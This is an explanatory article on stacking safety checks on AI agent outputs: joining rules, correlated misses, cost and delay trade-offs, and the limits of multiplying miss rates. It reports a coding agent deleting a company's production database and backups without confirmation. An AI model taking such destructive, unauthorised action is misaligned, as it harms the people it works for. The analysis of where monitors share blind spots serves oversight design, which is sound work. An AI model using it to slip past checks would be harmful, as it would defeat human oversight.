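# Layered review and single-stage review of AI outputs: when a further check improves safety and when it only adds delay

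## What counts as one check, several checks and a strict improvement

Layered review means passing an AI system's output, whether an answer to a user or an action on a computer, through more than one check before it takes effect. Single-stage review uses one check. A check can be a fixed rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. Developers use several checks for the same reason engineers put several barriers between a hazard and an accident. Every barrier lets something through, and the next one may stop it. But extra checks also stop harmless outputs, take time and cost money. Whether another check is worth adding depends mostly on how often it catches what the earlier ones missed.

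### One command and three possible checks

When an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and call other software, proposes to delete files, there may be no check before the deletion happens. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which draws on the founder's account. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the call went through without further verification or a confirmation step.

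A system could check such a command in three ways before running it. It could match the command's text against a rule. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can write the rule Bash(rm *), which blocks matching commands when the agent attempts them, according to Anthropic's documentation (rm is the usual Unix command for deleting files). The system could also use a second language model to assess whether the command fits what the user wanted, or it could ask a person to confirm.

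A check is anything that examines an output and either flags it or passes it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule layer on agent actions. The layer holds 174 text patterns but counts as one check because it returns one verdict. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never delete without asking", is not a check. Anthropic explains in its documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules.

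A check misses when it passes a harmful command, and its miss rate is the share of harmful commands that it passes. A rule against rm would miss a deletion sent as a request to a cloud provider, which is how PocketOS lost its database. A check raises a false alarm when it flags an acceptable command, such as one that clears a temporary folder, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable commands that it flags. Because the two rates are shares of different groups, turning them into counts also requires the base rate, which is the share of all commands that are harmful before any checks. With several checks, the joint miss rate is the share of harmful commands that every check passes.

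A flag is only a catch if something acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems made of several agents. Something had flagged a deviation in 31% of those runs, yet no response removed the fault. (The sample contains failures only, so it can't show how often a flag does its job, and a language model did the annotating.)

The verdict "send this to a person" is awkward to count for the same reason. One judge in Yang's data (a language model that gives a verdict on another model's output) answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions whose correct label was "block". Its miss rate on those actions is 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss because nobody may be there to pick the case up. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on that choice. A miss rate for a check that can defer means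 little unless we know who, if anyone, receives the deferred cases.

### Ways to join the verdicts

After the rule and the second model have both checked the deletion command, the system must combine the two results into one decision. Under the any-flag rule, the system blocks the command if at least one check flags it, so the command runs only if every check accepts it. Under the all-flag rule, the system blocks the command only if every check flags it.

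People often end up with the all-flag rule without choosing it, because it results whenever a second check sees only what the first one flagged and can clear it. Claude Code allows either arrangement. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode, in which a person reviews every action, and "deny" rules that block in every mode. With both in place, a deletion goes ahead only if the rule and the person both allow it, which is any-flag. An "ask" rule in a mode that otherwise runs commands without prompting produces all-flag instead. The person sees only the commands that match the rule and may approve them, so nobody reviews a deletion that the rule failed to recognise.

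Two other methods use more than a yes or no from each check. In uncertain-case escalation, a first check decides the clear cases and sends only the doubtful ones to a second. In the other method, each check scores how suspicious the command looks, and the system adds the scores, perhaps with weights, and blocks the command if the total exceeds a threshold. This can block a deletion that two checks each score as mildly suspicious, even if neither would have flagged it alone.

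Medicine has long combined tests in the same ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists an OR rule ("believe the positive"), an AND rule ("believe the negative"), a "believe the extreme" rule in which only indeterminate results get a second test, and regression methods for combining several results.

A numerical example shows how much the joining rule matters. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Two checks each miss 20% of the harmful commands and falsely flag 2% of the 9,900 acceptable ones, and their errors are independent.

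| Arrangement | Harmful commands let through | False alarms | Share of blocked commands that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| Two checks, any-flag | 4 | about 392 | 20% |
| Two checks, all-flag | 36 | about 4 | 94% |

Under any-flag, a harmful command gets through only if both checks miss it. The second check misses 20% of the 20 that the first misses, so 4 get through. An acceptable command must pass both checks, which happens 98% of 98% of the time, or 96.04%. The remaining 3.96% of the 9,900 acceptable commands are false alarms, or about 392. Under all-flag, both checks must catch a harmful command to stop it, so they stop 80% of 80, or 64, and let 36 through. A false alarm occurs only if both checks wrongly flag the same command, which happens for 2% of 198, or about 4. Because the same pair of checks lets through either 4 harmful commands or 36, depending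 on the rule, we learn almost nothing about safety from hearing that a developer "added a second check" unless we also know the rule.

The vocabulary makes this worse because research on verifiers, which are checks that accept or reject a model's answer, usually counts acceptances rather than flags. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses "all-accept" gating, where the system returns an answer only if every verifier accepts it. This is the any-flag rule, despite the word "all". *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same rule as "rejecting on any dissent". The medical "unanimity" rule that Fanshawe and colleagues describe requires every test to be positive, so it corresponds to all-flag. It is safer to identify a rule by what happens when the checks disagree than by its name. If the output is blocked, the rule is any-flag.

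### Order, delay and cost

How a system combines verdicts is separate from when it runs the checks. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* makes this distinction for medical imaging, where results can be combined with "and" or "or" and tests can be run in parallel or in series. If the rule and the second model run in parallel, the agent waits only as long as the slower one takes, but both must examine every command. If they run in series, their delays add up for any command that goes through both, but the second check may not have to examine every command.

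The joining rule determines how much less the second check has to read. In the example, the first check flags 278 commands, 80 of them harmful. Under any-flag, those 278 are already blocked, and the second check still has to read the other 9,722. Under all-flag, it reads only the 278. If the second check is a person, this difference can decide whether the scheme is affordable, which explains why having people review flags is appealing. But under all-flag, the second check can't catch harmful commands that the first check missed. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about a sensitive second test that never gets used because a poor first test came back negative.

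None of this changes accuracy as long as each check gives the verdict it would have given alone. The table's two rows for paired checks hold for either order and for simultaneous checks, but not when one check is given another's verdict or changes in response to it. For example, a person who knows that a model has approved the deletion may read it less closely, and the miss rate measured when that person works alone would then no longer apply in the stack.

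### Strict improvement and trade-off

A strict improvement means fewer misses with no more false alarms, or fewer false alarms with no more misses. Neither paired arrangement in the table is a strict improvement on the single check. Any-flag stops 16 more harmful commands but raises 194 more false alarms, about twelve for each extra catch. All-flag raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful commands. Such trade-offs are normal, because adding a check can only add flags under any-flag and only remove them under all-flag. For an any-flag addition to be a strict improvement, the new check must catch a harmful command that the first check missed and raise no false alarm that the first check had not already raised. A narrow rule that fires only on attempts to delete the production database might come close.

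A trade-off can still be worthwhile. If wrongly stopping a deletion delays the user by a few seconds and wrongly permitting one destroys months of customer records, twelve extra false alarms for each additional harmful command stopped seems acceptable. The ratio also depends on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 commands were harmful, the same second check under any-flag would stop 160 more of them and raise about 176 more false alarms, close to one for one. Many single checks have a threshold, and lowering it also reduces misses while adding false alarms, so the extra layer is an improvement only if the stack beats the single check at its best setting.

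Escalating uncertain cases is more likely to be a strict improvement, because the second check can correct errors in both directions. Suppose the first check can now return "unsure". Of the 100 harmful commands, it blocks 70, passes 10 and marks 20 as unsure. Of the 9,900 acceptable ones, it blocks 50, passes 9,500 and marks 350 as unsure. If it had to decide the unsure cases itself, and blocked 10 of the harmful commands and 148 of the acceptable ones, it would match the single check in the table, with 20 misses and 198 false alarms. If those 370 commands instead go to a second check that misses 20% of harmful commands and falsely flags 2% of acceptable ones, the totals fall to 14 misses and 57 false alarms.

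That improves both totals, and the second check reviews under 4% of the traffic. But this assumes that the second check performs as well on doubtful commands as on ordinary ones. If doubtful commands are just as hard for the second check to classify, and it does no better than the first check's guesses, the totals return to 20 and 198 and the escalation only adds delay.

The definition of a strict improvement excludes delay and cost. A second model that catches more harmful deletions without adding false alarms is a strict improvement even if it doubles the waiting time, though an operator may still reasonably decline to use it.

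### The multiplication argument and what it assumes

The usual argument for stacking checks is that their miss rates multiply. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful commands, then under any-flag only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. Yang uses measured rates to calculate that a rule layer that misses 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the arithmetic to ten layers. If each fails one time in ten, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single layer that fails once in a hundred. They discuss AI safety techniques in general, but the same reasoning applies to checks on outputs.

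Multiplying the miss rates requires that, among harmful commands, the second check misses just as often when the first has missed as when it has not. Two competent checks will agree about most commands because both are right, and their agreement is a problem only where they are wrong about the same ones.

There is rarely much reason to assume independence in advance. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says the assumption is common in medical decision-making partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. Newman and Kohn's (2018) textbook chapter, *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, calls departures from independence "probably the rule rather than the exception".

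Engineers of safety-critical systems also distrust multiplying failure rates. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the rates would give one joint failure in 100 million demands, an argument they call simplistic. They see no feasible way to validate that the failures are independent, though they allow that one can gain modest confidence in it. For AI checks, the accuracy of multiplication seems to depend on the pair. Yang found the product nearly right for a rule layer with a judge and far too optimistic for two judges.

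The misses of two checks are correlated when they coincide more often than they would by chance. *Defense in Depth* (2019) illustrates this with overlapping areas. Each area represents the cases that one defence fails to stop, and the overlap represents the cases that get past both. Correlation makes the overlap larger without changing the size of either area, so measuring each check alone won't reveal it. In the running example, each check misses 20 of the 100 harmful commands. Under any-flag, the pair lets through 4 if the misses are unrelated, all 20 if they are identical, and none if the two checks never miss the same command. If the failures of Dung and Mai's ten layers are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, as often as a single layer does.

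Some overlap comes from a shared part, such as the single power supply behind the alarms, cameras and digital locks in OscarD's *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025). Other overlap occurs because some cases are hard for every check. If a deletion sits inside an innocent-looking script, the rule may find no pattern to match, and the second model and a tired person may each overlook it for different reasons. Building the checks differently makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out for protective barriers in general.

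False alarms can overlap too, which helps under any-flag because if both checks flag the same harmless commands, the second adds no new interruptions. The worst pairing has shared misses and separate false alarms. If two judges miss the same 20 disguised deletions but their false alarms are unrelated, 20 harmful commands still get through and false alarms rise from 198 to about 392, so the user is worse off than with one judge.

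## Probability theory for two checks

Multiplying the two checks' miss rates understates what gets past both by an amount that depends on phi, the correlation between their misses. Given phi and each check's miss rate, simple algebra gives the joint miss rate, the conditions for a strict improvement and the point at which a second check is worth adding.

### The joint miss rate

Consider only the harmful outputs, and give each check a score of 1 for every output it misses and 0 for every output it catches. The average of a check's scores is its miss rate, m1 for the first check and m2 for the second. The product of the two scores is 1 only if both checks miss the output, so the average of the products is the joint miss rate, J. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. It equals their covariance, J − m1·m2, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(m1(1−m1))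 and √(m2(1−m2)). Solving for J gives:

J = m1·m2 + phi·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The term m1·m2 is the figure from the multiplication argument, and the remaining term is the increase from overlap. For two checks that each miss 20% of harmful commands, J is 4% plus phi times 16%. If phi is 0.4, the pair misses 10.4% of them. The second check then misses 52% of the harmful commands that got past the first, even though it misses only 20% overall.

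Two of the judges in Yang's data each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 6 actions. They both missed 29, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed (a phi of about 0.43). The rule layer and one of these judges both missed only 7, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent.

Phi can't always reach 1, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. If m1 is the smaller, the highest possible phi is √(m1(1−m2) / (m2(1−m1))). For a strong check that misses 5% and a weak one that misses 50%, the maximum is 0.23. With a phi of 0.2, the weak check misses 94% of what the strong one misses, even though 0.2 looks low. Yang therefore reports phi both on its own and as a fraction of its maximum. When the two miss rates differ a lot, it is safer to measure the share of one check's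 misses that the other catches.

### Strict improvement with fixed thresholds

False alarms need the same bookkeeping. Let f1 and f2 be the two false alarm rates, and let g be the share of harmless outputs that both checks flag. The two joining rules then give:

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | m1 | f1 |
| Both, any-flag | J | f1 + f2 − g |
| Both, all-flag | m1 + m2 − J | g |

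J can't be larger than m1 or m2, and g can't be larger than f1 or f2, so any-flag can only lower misses and raise false alarms, while all-flag can only do the reverse. Any-flag strictly improves on the first check alone only if J is below m1 and g equals f2. All-flag does so only if g is below f1 and J equals m2, which means the second check never clears a harmful output that the first had caught. Both conditions are hard to meet with a general-purpose second check, but a check that confirms flags by looking up a fact, such as whether the folder marked for deletion is temporary, has a better chance.

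The table also shows that the kind of overlap that helps is reversed under all-flag, where the checks should catch the same harmful outputs but raise different false alarms. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* for medical tests that return scores, under several standard models of how two scores vary together. An operator can't tell from a single agreement rate whether the agreement between two checks helps, because that rate combines harmful and harmless outputs.

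Mastrianni and colleagues also applied their theory to mammograms. In one dataset, with 119 cancerous and 271 non-cancerous test images, radiologists alone missed 23.7% of cancers and falsely flagged 23.2% of non-cancerous images. The researchers calculated what would happen if an AI check cleared some images before a radiologist saw them, which is an all-flag arrangement. At one AI setting, the miss rate would rise to 37.8% and the false alarm rate would fall to 6.6%. The pair would catch 62% of cancers, more than the 55% obtained by multiplying their separate catch rates, because the AI and the radiologists tended to catch the same ones. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as before. The researchers call this unlikely, since radiologists change their thresholds when the disease becomes more or less common among the images they see.

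### Strict improvement with movable thresholds

The fair way to judge the AI check in the mammogram example is to compare the pair with a radiologist alone at the same false alarm rate. The trade-off itself doesn't settle whether the check was useful, because a radiologist working alone could also get the false alarm rate down to 6.6% by flagging only the more obvious cases, and would miss more cancers as a result. On the curves that Mastrianni and colleagues fitted, the pair caught more cancers than the radiologist alone when the false alarm rate was below about 15%, even though the AI was the weaker reader at every setting. The 15% is approximate because the researchers had only one real operating point for the radiologists and had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve.

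The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why a weak second check can help a strong first one. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given result occurs among harmful outputs than among harmless ones. Flagging outputs whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff catches the most harmful outputs of any rule that keeps the false alarm rate under the same limit, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) also explains that, on a graph of catch rate against false alarm rate, this rule's curve lies on or above the result of any other rule that uses the same information.

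With two checks, the "result" is the pair of verdicts or scores. A joint rule can ignore the second check, so the best joint rule catches at least as many harmful outputs as the first check alone at the same false alarm rate. It catches more at some false alarm rate only if the second check adds information that the first lacks. If, among outputs with the same first score, the second check's scores have the same distribution for harmful and harmless outputs, then the likelihood ratio depends only on the first score and the second check doesn't help at any threshold.

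"Somewhere" is an important qualification when the checks return only yes or no. In the running example, both checks flag 64% of harmful commands and 0.04% of acceptable ones, a likelihood ratio of 1,600. For a command that only one check flags, the ratio is about 8, whichever check it is. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the best joint rule blocks everything that both flag and half of what only one flags. It catches 80% of harmful commands, the same as the first check alone. The second check helps only if the operator will accept more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 3.96%, the any-flag rule catches 96%, whereas a single yes-or-no check could reach that rate only by blocking additional commands at random, and would catch 80.4%.

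Scores with adjustable thresholds do much better. Assume each check's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with equal spread and the curves far enough apart for one check to miss 20% at a 2% false alarm rate. If the two checks' scores are independent within each group, a pair held to the same 2% false alarm rate gives the following results.

| Arrangement, all at a 2% false alarm rate | Miss rate |
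|---|---|
| One check | 20% |
| Two checks, any-flag, each with a stricter threshold for flagging | 8% |
| Two checks, all-flag, each with a looser threshold for flagging | 7% |
| Two checks, sum of scores against one threshold | 2% |

All three ways of pairing the checks beat a single check. Under any-flag, each check has to cut its false alarm rate to about 1%, so it misses 28% of harmful commands alone, but the pair misses 8%. Adding the scores works best because it also catches commands that look mildly suspicious to both checks. The gain shrinks as the scores become more correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 in both groups, the sum misses 10%, and with a correlation of 1 it misses 20%, no better than one check.

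These figures are the best case, since reaching them requires the operator to know the score distributions well enough to place the thresholds. Some checks also have no threshold the operator can adjust. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that hospitals can't tune a purchased algorithm or a human radiologist in this way, and the same is true of a purchased safety classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

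### A test on what the first check passed

Even without score distributions, an operator of an any-flag stack can ask whether, among the outputs the first check passed, the second check flags a larger share of the harmful ones than of the harmless ones. If it doesn't, adding it is no better than blocking some of the passed outputs at random.

A second check multiplies the odds that a passed output is harmful by the share of the remaining harmful outputs that it passes, divided by the share of the remaining harmless outputs that it passes. The odds fall only if this ratio is below 1. In the running example, the second check cuts the harmful outputs from 20 to 4 but the harmless ones only from 9,702 to about 9,508, so the odds fall to about a fifth of their earlier value.

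Han proves the equivalent condition for verifiers that accept or reject a model's answers. One of Han's numerical examples shows how much weaker a check can be when it sees only answers that an earlier check accepted. In the example, half of the answers are wrong, and on average a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and 67% of correct ones. One verifier raises the share of correct answers among those returned from 50% to 69%. A second raises it to 75%, compared with 83% if its errors were independent of the first's. The gain is smaller because the wrong answers that the first verifier accepts are mostly the convincing ones, and the second accepts 51% of them. Han chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so they are not evidence of how any real pair of verifiers behaves.

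A second check can pass the test and still add little safety. A check that flags 3% of the harmful outputs that survive the first check and 2% of the harmless ones passes, but in the running example it would stop less than one extra harmful command and raise about 194 new false alarms.

The test also takes a lot of labelling on live traffic, because harmful commands are rare among those that pass the first check. In the example, only 20 of the 9,722 passed commands are harmful, so collecting 50 harmful ones would mean labelling about 24,000 passed commands by a more reliable method. It takes less work to run the first check on a set of known harmful outputs and give the second check whatever gets through, but the result then depends on whether the set resembles the harmful outputs that the system produces.

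### Two weak checks or one strong check

A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between adding a second cheap check and replacing the first with a better one. If two checks each miss a share m of harmful outputs and the better one misses a share s, the any-flag pair misses fewer only if phi is below (s − m²) / (m(1−m)). Against a strong check that misses 10%, the break-even values are:

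| Miss rate of each weak check | Pair wins if phi is below |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.05 |

If two independent checks each have a miss rate above about 32%, together they miss more than the single strong check. With miss rates that high, the pair can outperform the strong check only if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The median phi in Yang's data is 0.43 for pairs of judges, if a verdict of "review" counts as a miss, and 0.01 for the rule layer paired with a judge. Two checks that each miss 20% would together miss 10.9% at a phi of 0.43, slightly more than the strong check, and about 4% at a phi of 0.01. These figures are rough guides, because phi measured at one pair of miss rates may not hold for checks with different ones.

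All the break-even values assume that the pair and the strong check have the same false alarm rate, and usually they don't. Suppose every check here has a false alarm rate of 2%. Under any-flag, two checks with unrelated false alarms have a combined rate of 3.96%. The strong check should be allowed 3.96% too, and loosening its threshold that far would reduce its miss rate from 10% to about 5.7%, if its scores follow the same bell curves as before. Two checks that each miss 20% then miss less than the strong check only if phi is below about 0.11, compared with 0.38 without matching. Two checks that each miss 30% miss more than the strong check even if their misses are independent. Many claims that several weak checks beat one strong check probably depend on not matching the false alarm rates.

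Improving one check doesn't always improve the stack either. Yang added cloud-specific rules to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang placed the improved layer behind any three of the four judges, it caught no harmful actions that the original layer had missed there. The judges were already catching almost everything that the new rules caught.

### Delay in sequence, side by side and in a queue

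If two checks run in sequence, the average wait is t1 + s·t2, where t1 and t2 are the times the checks take and s is the share of outputs that the first sends on. For example, a rule-based first check might need 0.2 seconds and a second model 2 seconds. Under any-flag in sequence, the first check sends on the 97% of commands that it passes, so the average wait is 2.14 seconds. Running the two in parallel cuts the wait to 2 seconds, the time of the slower check, but the second model then also has to read the 3% that the first would have blocked. The difference of 0.14 seconds is a weak reason to choose either arrangement.

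Under all-flag in sequence, the first check sends only the commands it flags to the second. The average wait is 0.26 seconds, but most commands wait 0.2 seconds and the flagged ones wait 2.2. When harmful outputs are rare, the share sent on is close to the first check's false alarm rate. This follows from a formula that Mastrianni and colleagues give for the share of patients a first test rules out.

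The operator can choose what share of cases uncertain-case escalation sends to the second check. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that when a check may answer "undecided" but must keep both error rates under set limits, the rule that leaves the fewest cases undecided uses two cutoffs on the likelihood ratio. The check flags cases above the upper cutoff, passes those below the lower one and sends the rest to the second check. Tighter error limits move the cutoffs apart, so more cases go to the second check.

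Human reviewers add a delay that this arithmetic leaves out, because cases wait in a queue. In the standard model of a queue with one server, cases arrive at random and take varying times to handle. The average time from arrival to decision is 1 divided by the difference between the handling rate and the arrival rate. A reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour takes 2 minutes on each, on average. If 15 cases arrive per hour, the average case is finished 4 minutes after it arrives. At 27 an hour it takes 20 minutes, at 29 it takes an hour, and at 30 or more the backlog grows without limit.

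A slightly worse first check can therefore overwhelm the human reviewer. Suppose agents issue 1,000 commands an hour, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer sees only what the first check flags. At a 2% false alarm rate, 27.8 flags arrive per hour and each waits an average of 27 minutes for a decision. At 2.2%, only two more flags arrive per hour, but if that load continues, the average wait for a decision settles at about four and a half hours. Because the average review time is a poor predictor of the wait, an operator who plans for human review should measure the flag rate at busy times and leave spare capacity.

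### When another check is worth its cost

A second check under any-flag is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its new false alarms plus the cost of delaying everything sent on to it. Per output, the condition is:

b·m1·c·H > (1−b)·(1−f1)·a·F + s·D

Here b is the base rate. Among outputs that pass the first check, c is the share of harmful ones that the second check catches, and a is the share of harmless ones that it flags. H is the loss from one harmful output getting through, F the loss from one false alarm, and D the loss from one use of the second check, including delay and computing. Phi enters through c, which equals 1 − J/m1.

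We measure all losses in minutes of a user's time. A false alarm takes up 5 minutes, and each use of the second check takes 2 seconds. The checks are the pair from the running example, and there are 10,000 commands.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful commands stopped (phi = 0) | 16 | 1.6 |
| New false alarms | 194 | 196 |
| Cost of new false alarms | 970 minutes | 979 minutes |
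| Cost of delay | 324 minutes | 326 minutes |
| Harm per command at which the check breaks even (phi = 0) | 81 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| The same with phi = 0.4 | 2.2 hours | 22.7 hours |

The second check's benefit is proportional to the base rate of harmful outputs, while its drawbacks hardly change because nearly all the traffic is harmless. If harmful outputs become ten times rarer, the break-even harm therefore becomes about ten times larger. A developer who trains the underlying model to misbehave less often weakens the case for the second check. Correlation matters less in this example, since a phi of 0.4 raises the break-even harm by about two thirds.

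The harm from losing a production database exceeds every break-even figure in the table, while the harm from a clumsy sentence in a chat reply is below all of them. This favours limiting the second check to dangerous actions, such as deletions and payments. That limit avoids most of the delay and false alarms, and the base rate of serious harm is higher among the actions checked.

The same arithmetic applies to all-flag, where the second check reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a base rate of 1%, it clears 194 false alarms, saving 970 minutes, but releases 16 harmful commands that the first check had caught and adds 9 minutes of delay. It is worth adding if the harm from one such command is equivalent to losing less than about 60 minutes. Under any-flag, the second check is worth adding if that harm is equivalent to more than 81 minutes. Between 60 and 81 minutes, the single check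 is the best of the three options because neither way of using the second check makes up for the delay.

### One approval or several

Economists have studied the same choice. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways for fallible people to choose investment projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. This is the any-flag rule. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and one acceptance is enough, which makes it the all-flag rule. Accepting a bad project corresponds to a miss, and rejecting a good one corresponds to a false alarm.

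If every screener has the same error rates in both systems, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy. The systems differ only on projects that get a mixed review, so Sah and Stiglitz compare them on those projects alone. The polyarchy does better if those projects would make money on average, and the hierarchy does better if they would lose money. In the running example, exactly one check flags 32 harmful commands and 388 acceptable ones. Blocking these commands is right if letting one harmful command through is worse than about twelve false alarms.

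By the mixed-review argument, a larger share of good projects favours the polyarchy, as does a larger gain from a good project relative to the loss from a bad one. If good and bad projects are equally common and equally important, the polyarchy performs better when a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. For AI outputs, rare or minor harms therefore favour giving blocked outputs a second review, while frequent or severe harms favour requiring every check to accept.

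Sah and Stiglitz then let the screeners choose their own standards, and some of these conclusions change. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts and that some of the projects it sees are another firm's rejects, so it sets a stricter standard than a bureau in a hierarchy does. It is then no longer certain that the polyarchy accepts more good projects. In one worked case, where good and bad projects have equal stakes and screeners' errors are uniformly distributed, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good. With fixed standards, a poor mix of projects had counted against it. A comparison of joining rules that holds every threshold fixed may therefore point the wrong way once developers retune each check for its place in the stack. (The screeners in this model adjust rationally, whereas people may also just relax because another check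 exists.)

A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), adds the cost of each evaluation and lets the number of screeners vary. The best number of levels in a hierarchy falls when evaluation becomes more expensive or the projects become better, which agrees with the break-even figures above. The paper also compares both systems with a committee whose members all evaluate every project at once. The committee needs the most evaluations but causes the least delay, and the hierarchy causes the most.

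*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) states that if evaluations cost nothing, enough decision makers in a suitable arrangement could reach perfect decisions, provided that each does better than chance. But the models in the other two papers multiply the screeners' acceptance probabilities, which assumes that their errors on a given project are independent. If all the available checks miss the same kinds of bad output, adding more of them will not catch those outputs, even if evaluations are free.

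## Probability theory for many checks with shared blind spots

Checks built separately can still miss the same harmful outputs, because some outputs are hard for almost any check to catch. Software engineers worked out the probability theory behind this in the 1980s, when they hoped that programs written separately for the same task would rarely fail together. Newer work applies the idea to long stacks of AI checks, where shared misses limit how much each further check can help.

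### Why separately built checks fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, consider all the programs that people might write to one specification and what share of them would fail on each input. The equivalent for checks is θ (theta), the share of all possible checks of a given kind that would miss a particular harmful output. The harder the output is to catch, the higher its θ. A plain command to delete a database might have a θ of 0.05, and the same deletion buried in an innocent-looking script might have a θ of 0.8.

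If two checks come from this pool at random, the chance that both miss a given output is θ². The joint miss rate J is the average of θ² over all harmful outputs, and the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance:

J = m² + Var(θ)

Here m, the average of θ, is the miss rate of a single check. Comparing this with the formula for J in terms of phi shows that phi equals Var(θ) divided by m(1−m). The misses are therefore independent only if every harmful output is equally hard to catch. A low miss rate doesn't guarantee independence, because θ can still vary between outputs.

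In the running example, each check misses 20 of 100 harmful commands. Suppose 80 of the commands are easy to catch, with a θ of 0.05, and the other 20 are hard, with a θ of 0.8. Each check then misses 4 of the easy commands and 16 of the hard ones. Both checks miss 0.2 of the easy ones and 12.8 of the hard ones, so 13 commands get past the pair, compared with the 4 that multiplying their miss rates would give. A miss by the first check is evidence that the command is hard to catch, which makes a miss by the second more likely.

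*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to two identical emergency pumps. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In this version of the model, a component can behave differently on two occasions under the same conditions. This suits a language model whose verdict can change between readings of the same output.

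Assuming independence can greatly understate how often failures coincide. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands. Because the failures are concentrated on the same few hard demands, they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

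Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running a million test cases on 27 separately written programs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average benefit was a poor predictor of any particular group's reliability. For the same reason, an operator has to measure how often two particular checks miss the same error.

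### Checks that work in different ways

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs that come from deliberately different methods. For checks, the two methods might be reading a command's text and looking up what the command would delete. Each harmful output now has two difficulties, θA for the first method and θB for the second, and the joint miss rate becomes:

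J = mA·mB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is negative when outputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than two independent checks. Suppose the lookup misses only 5% of the 20 commands that are hard for the text reader, but 23.75% of the other 80, perhaps because some lookups time out. It still misses 20 commands in total, but the two checks together miss fewer than 2, compared with 4 under independence and 13 for two text readers.

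This remains mostly a theoretical possibility. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but its programmers had planted the errors, and the data from Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive correlation. Even with a positive covariance, though, two checks that use different methods together miss less than two that use the same method, if the methods are otherwise equally good. With five checks and three such methods, it is best to spread the checks as evenly as possible (two, two and one).

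If the second method is much less accurate, however, two checks by the better method may miss fewer errors than one check by each. It can also be hard to tell in advance which methods will miss different errors. For language-model judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

### What a stack of independent checks would achieve

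Much of the appeal of long stacks comes from a calculation that assumes the checks are independent. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) considers answers that pass through a stack of checks under the any-flag rule, and calculates their odds of correctness, which are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. A check that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies these odds by 4, and each further independent check with the same acceptance rates multiplies them by 4 again.

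If 55% of the answers are correct initially, the odds of a correct answer are 1.22 to 1. After five such checks, they are about 1,250 to 1, so fewer than 0.1% of the returned answers are wrong. Aksu estimates that reaching the same error rate by taking the most common answer would require generating about 1,400 answers. Checking takes a few dozen calls, including those to replace rejected answers.

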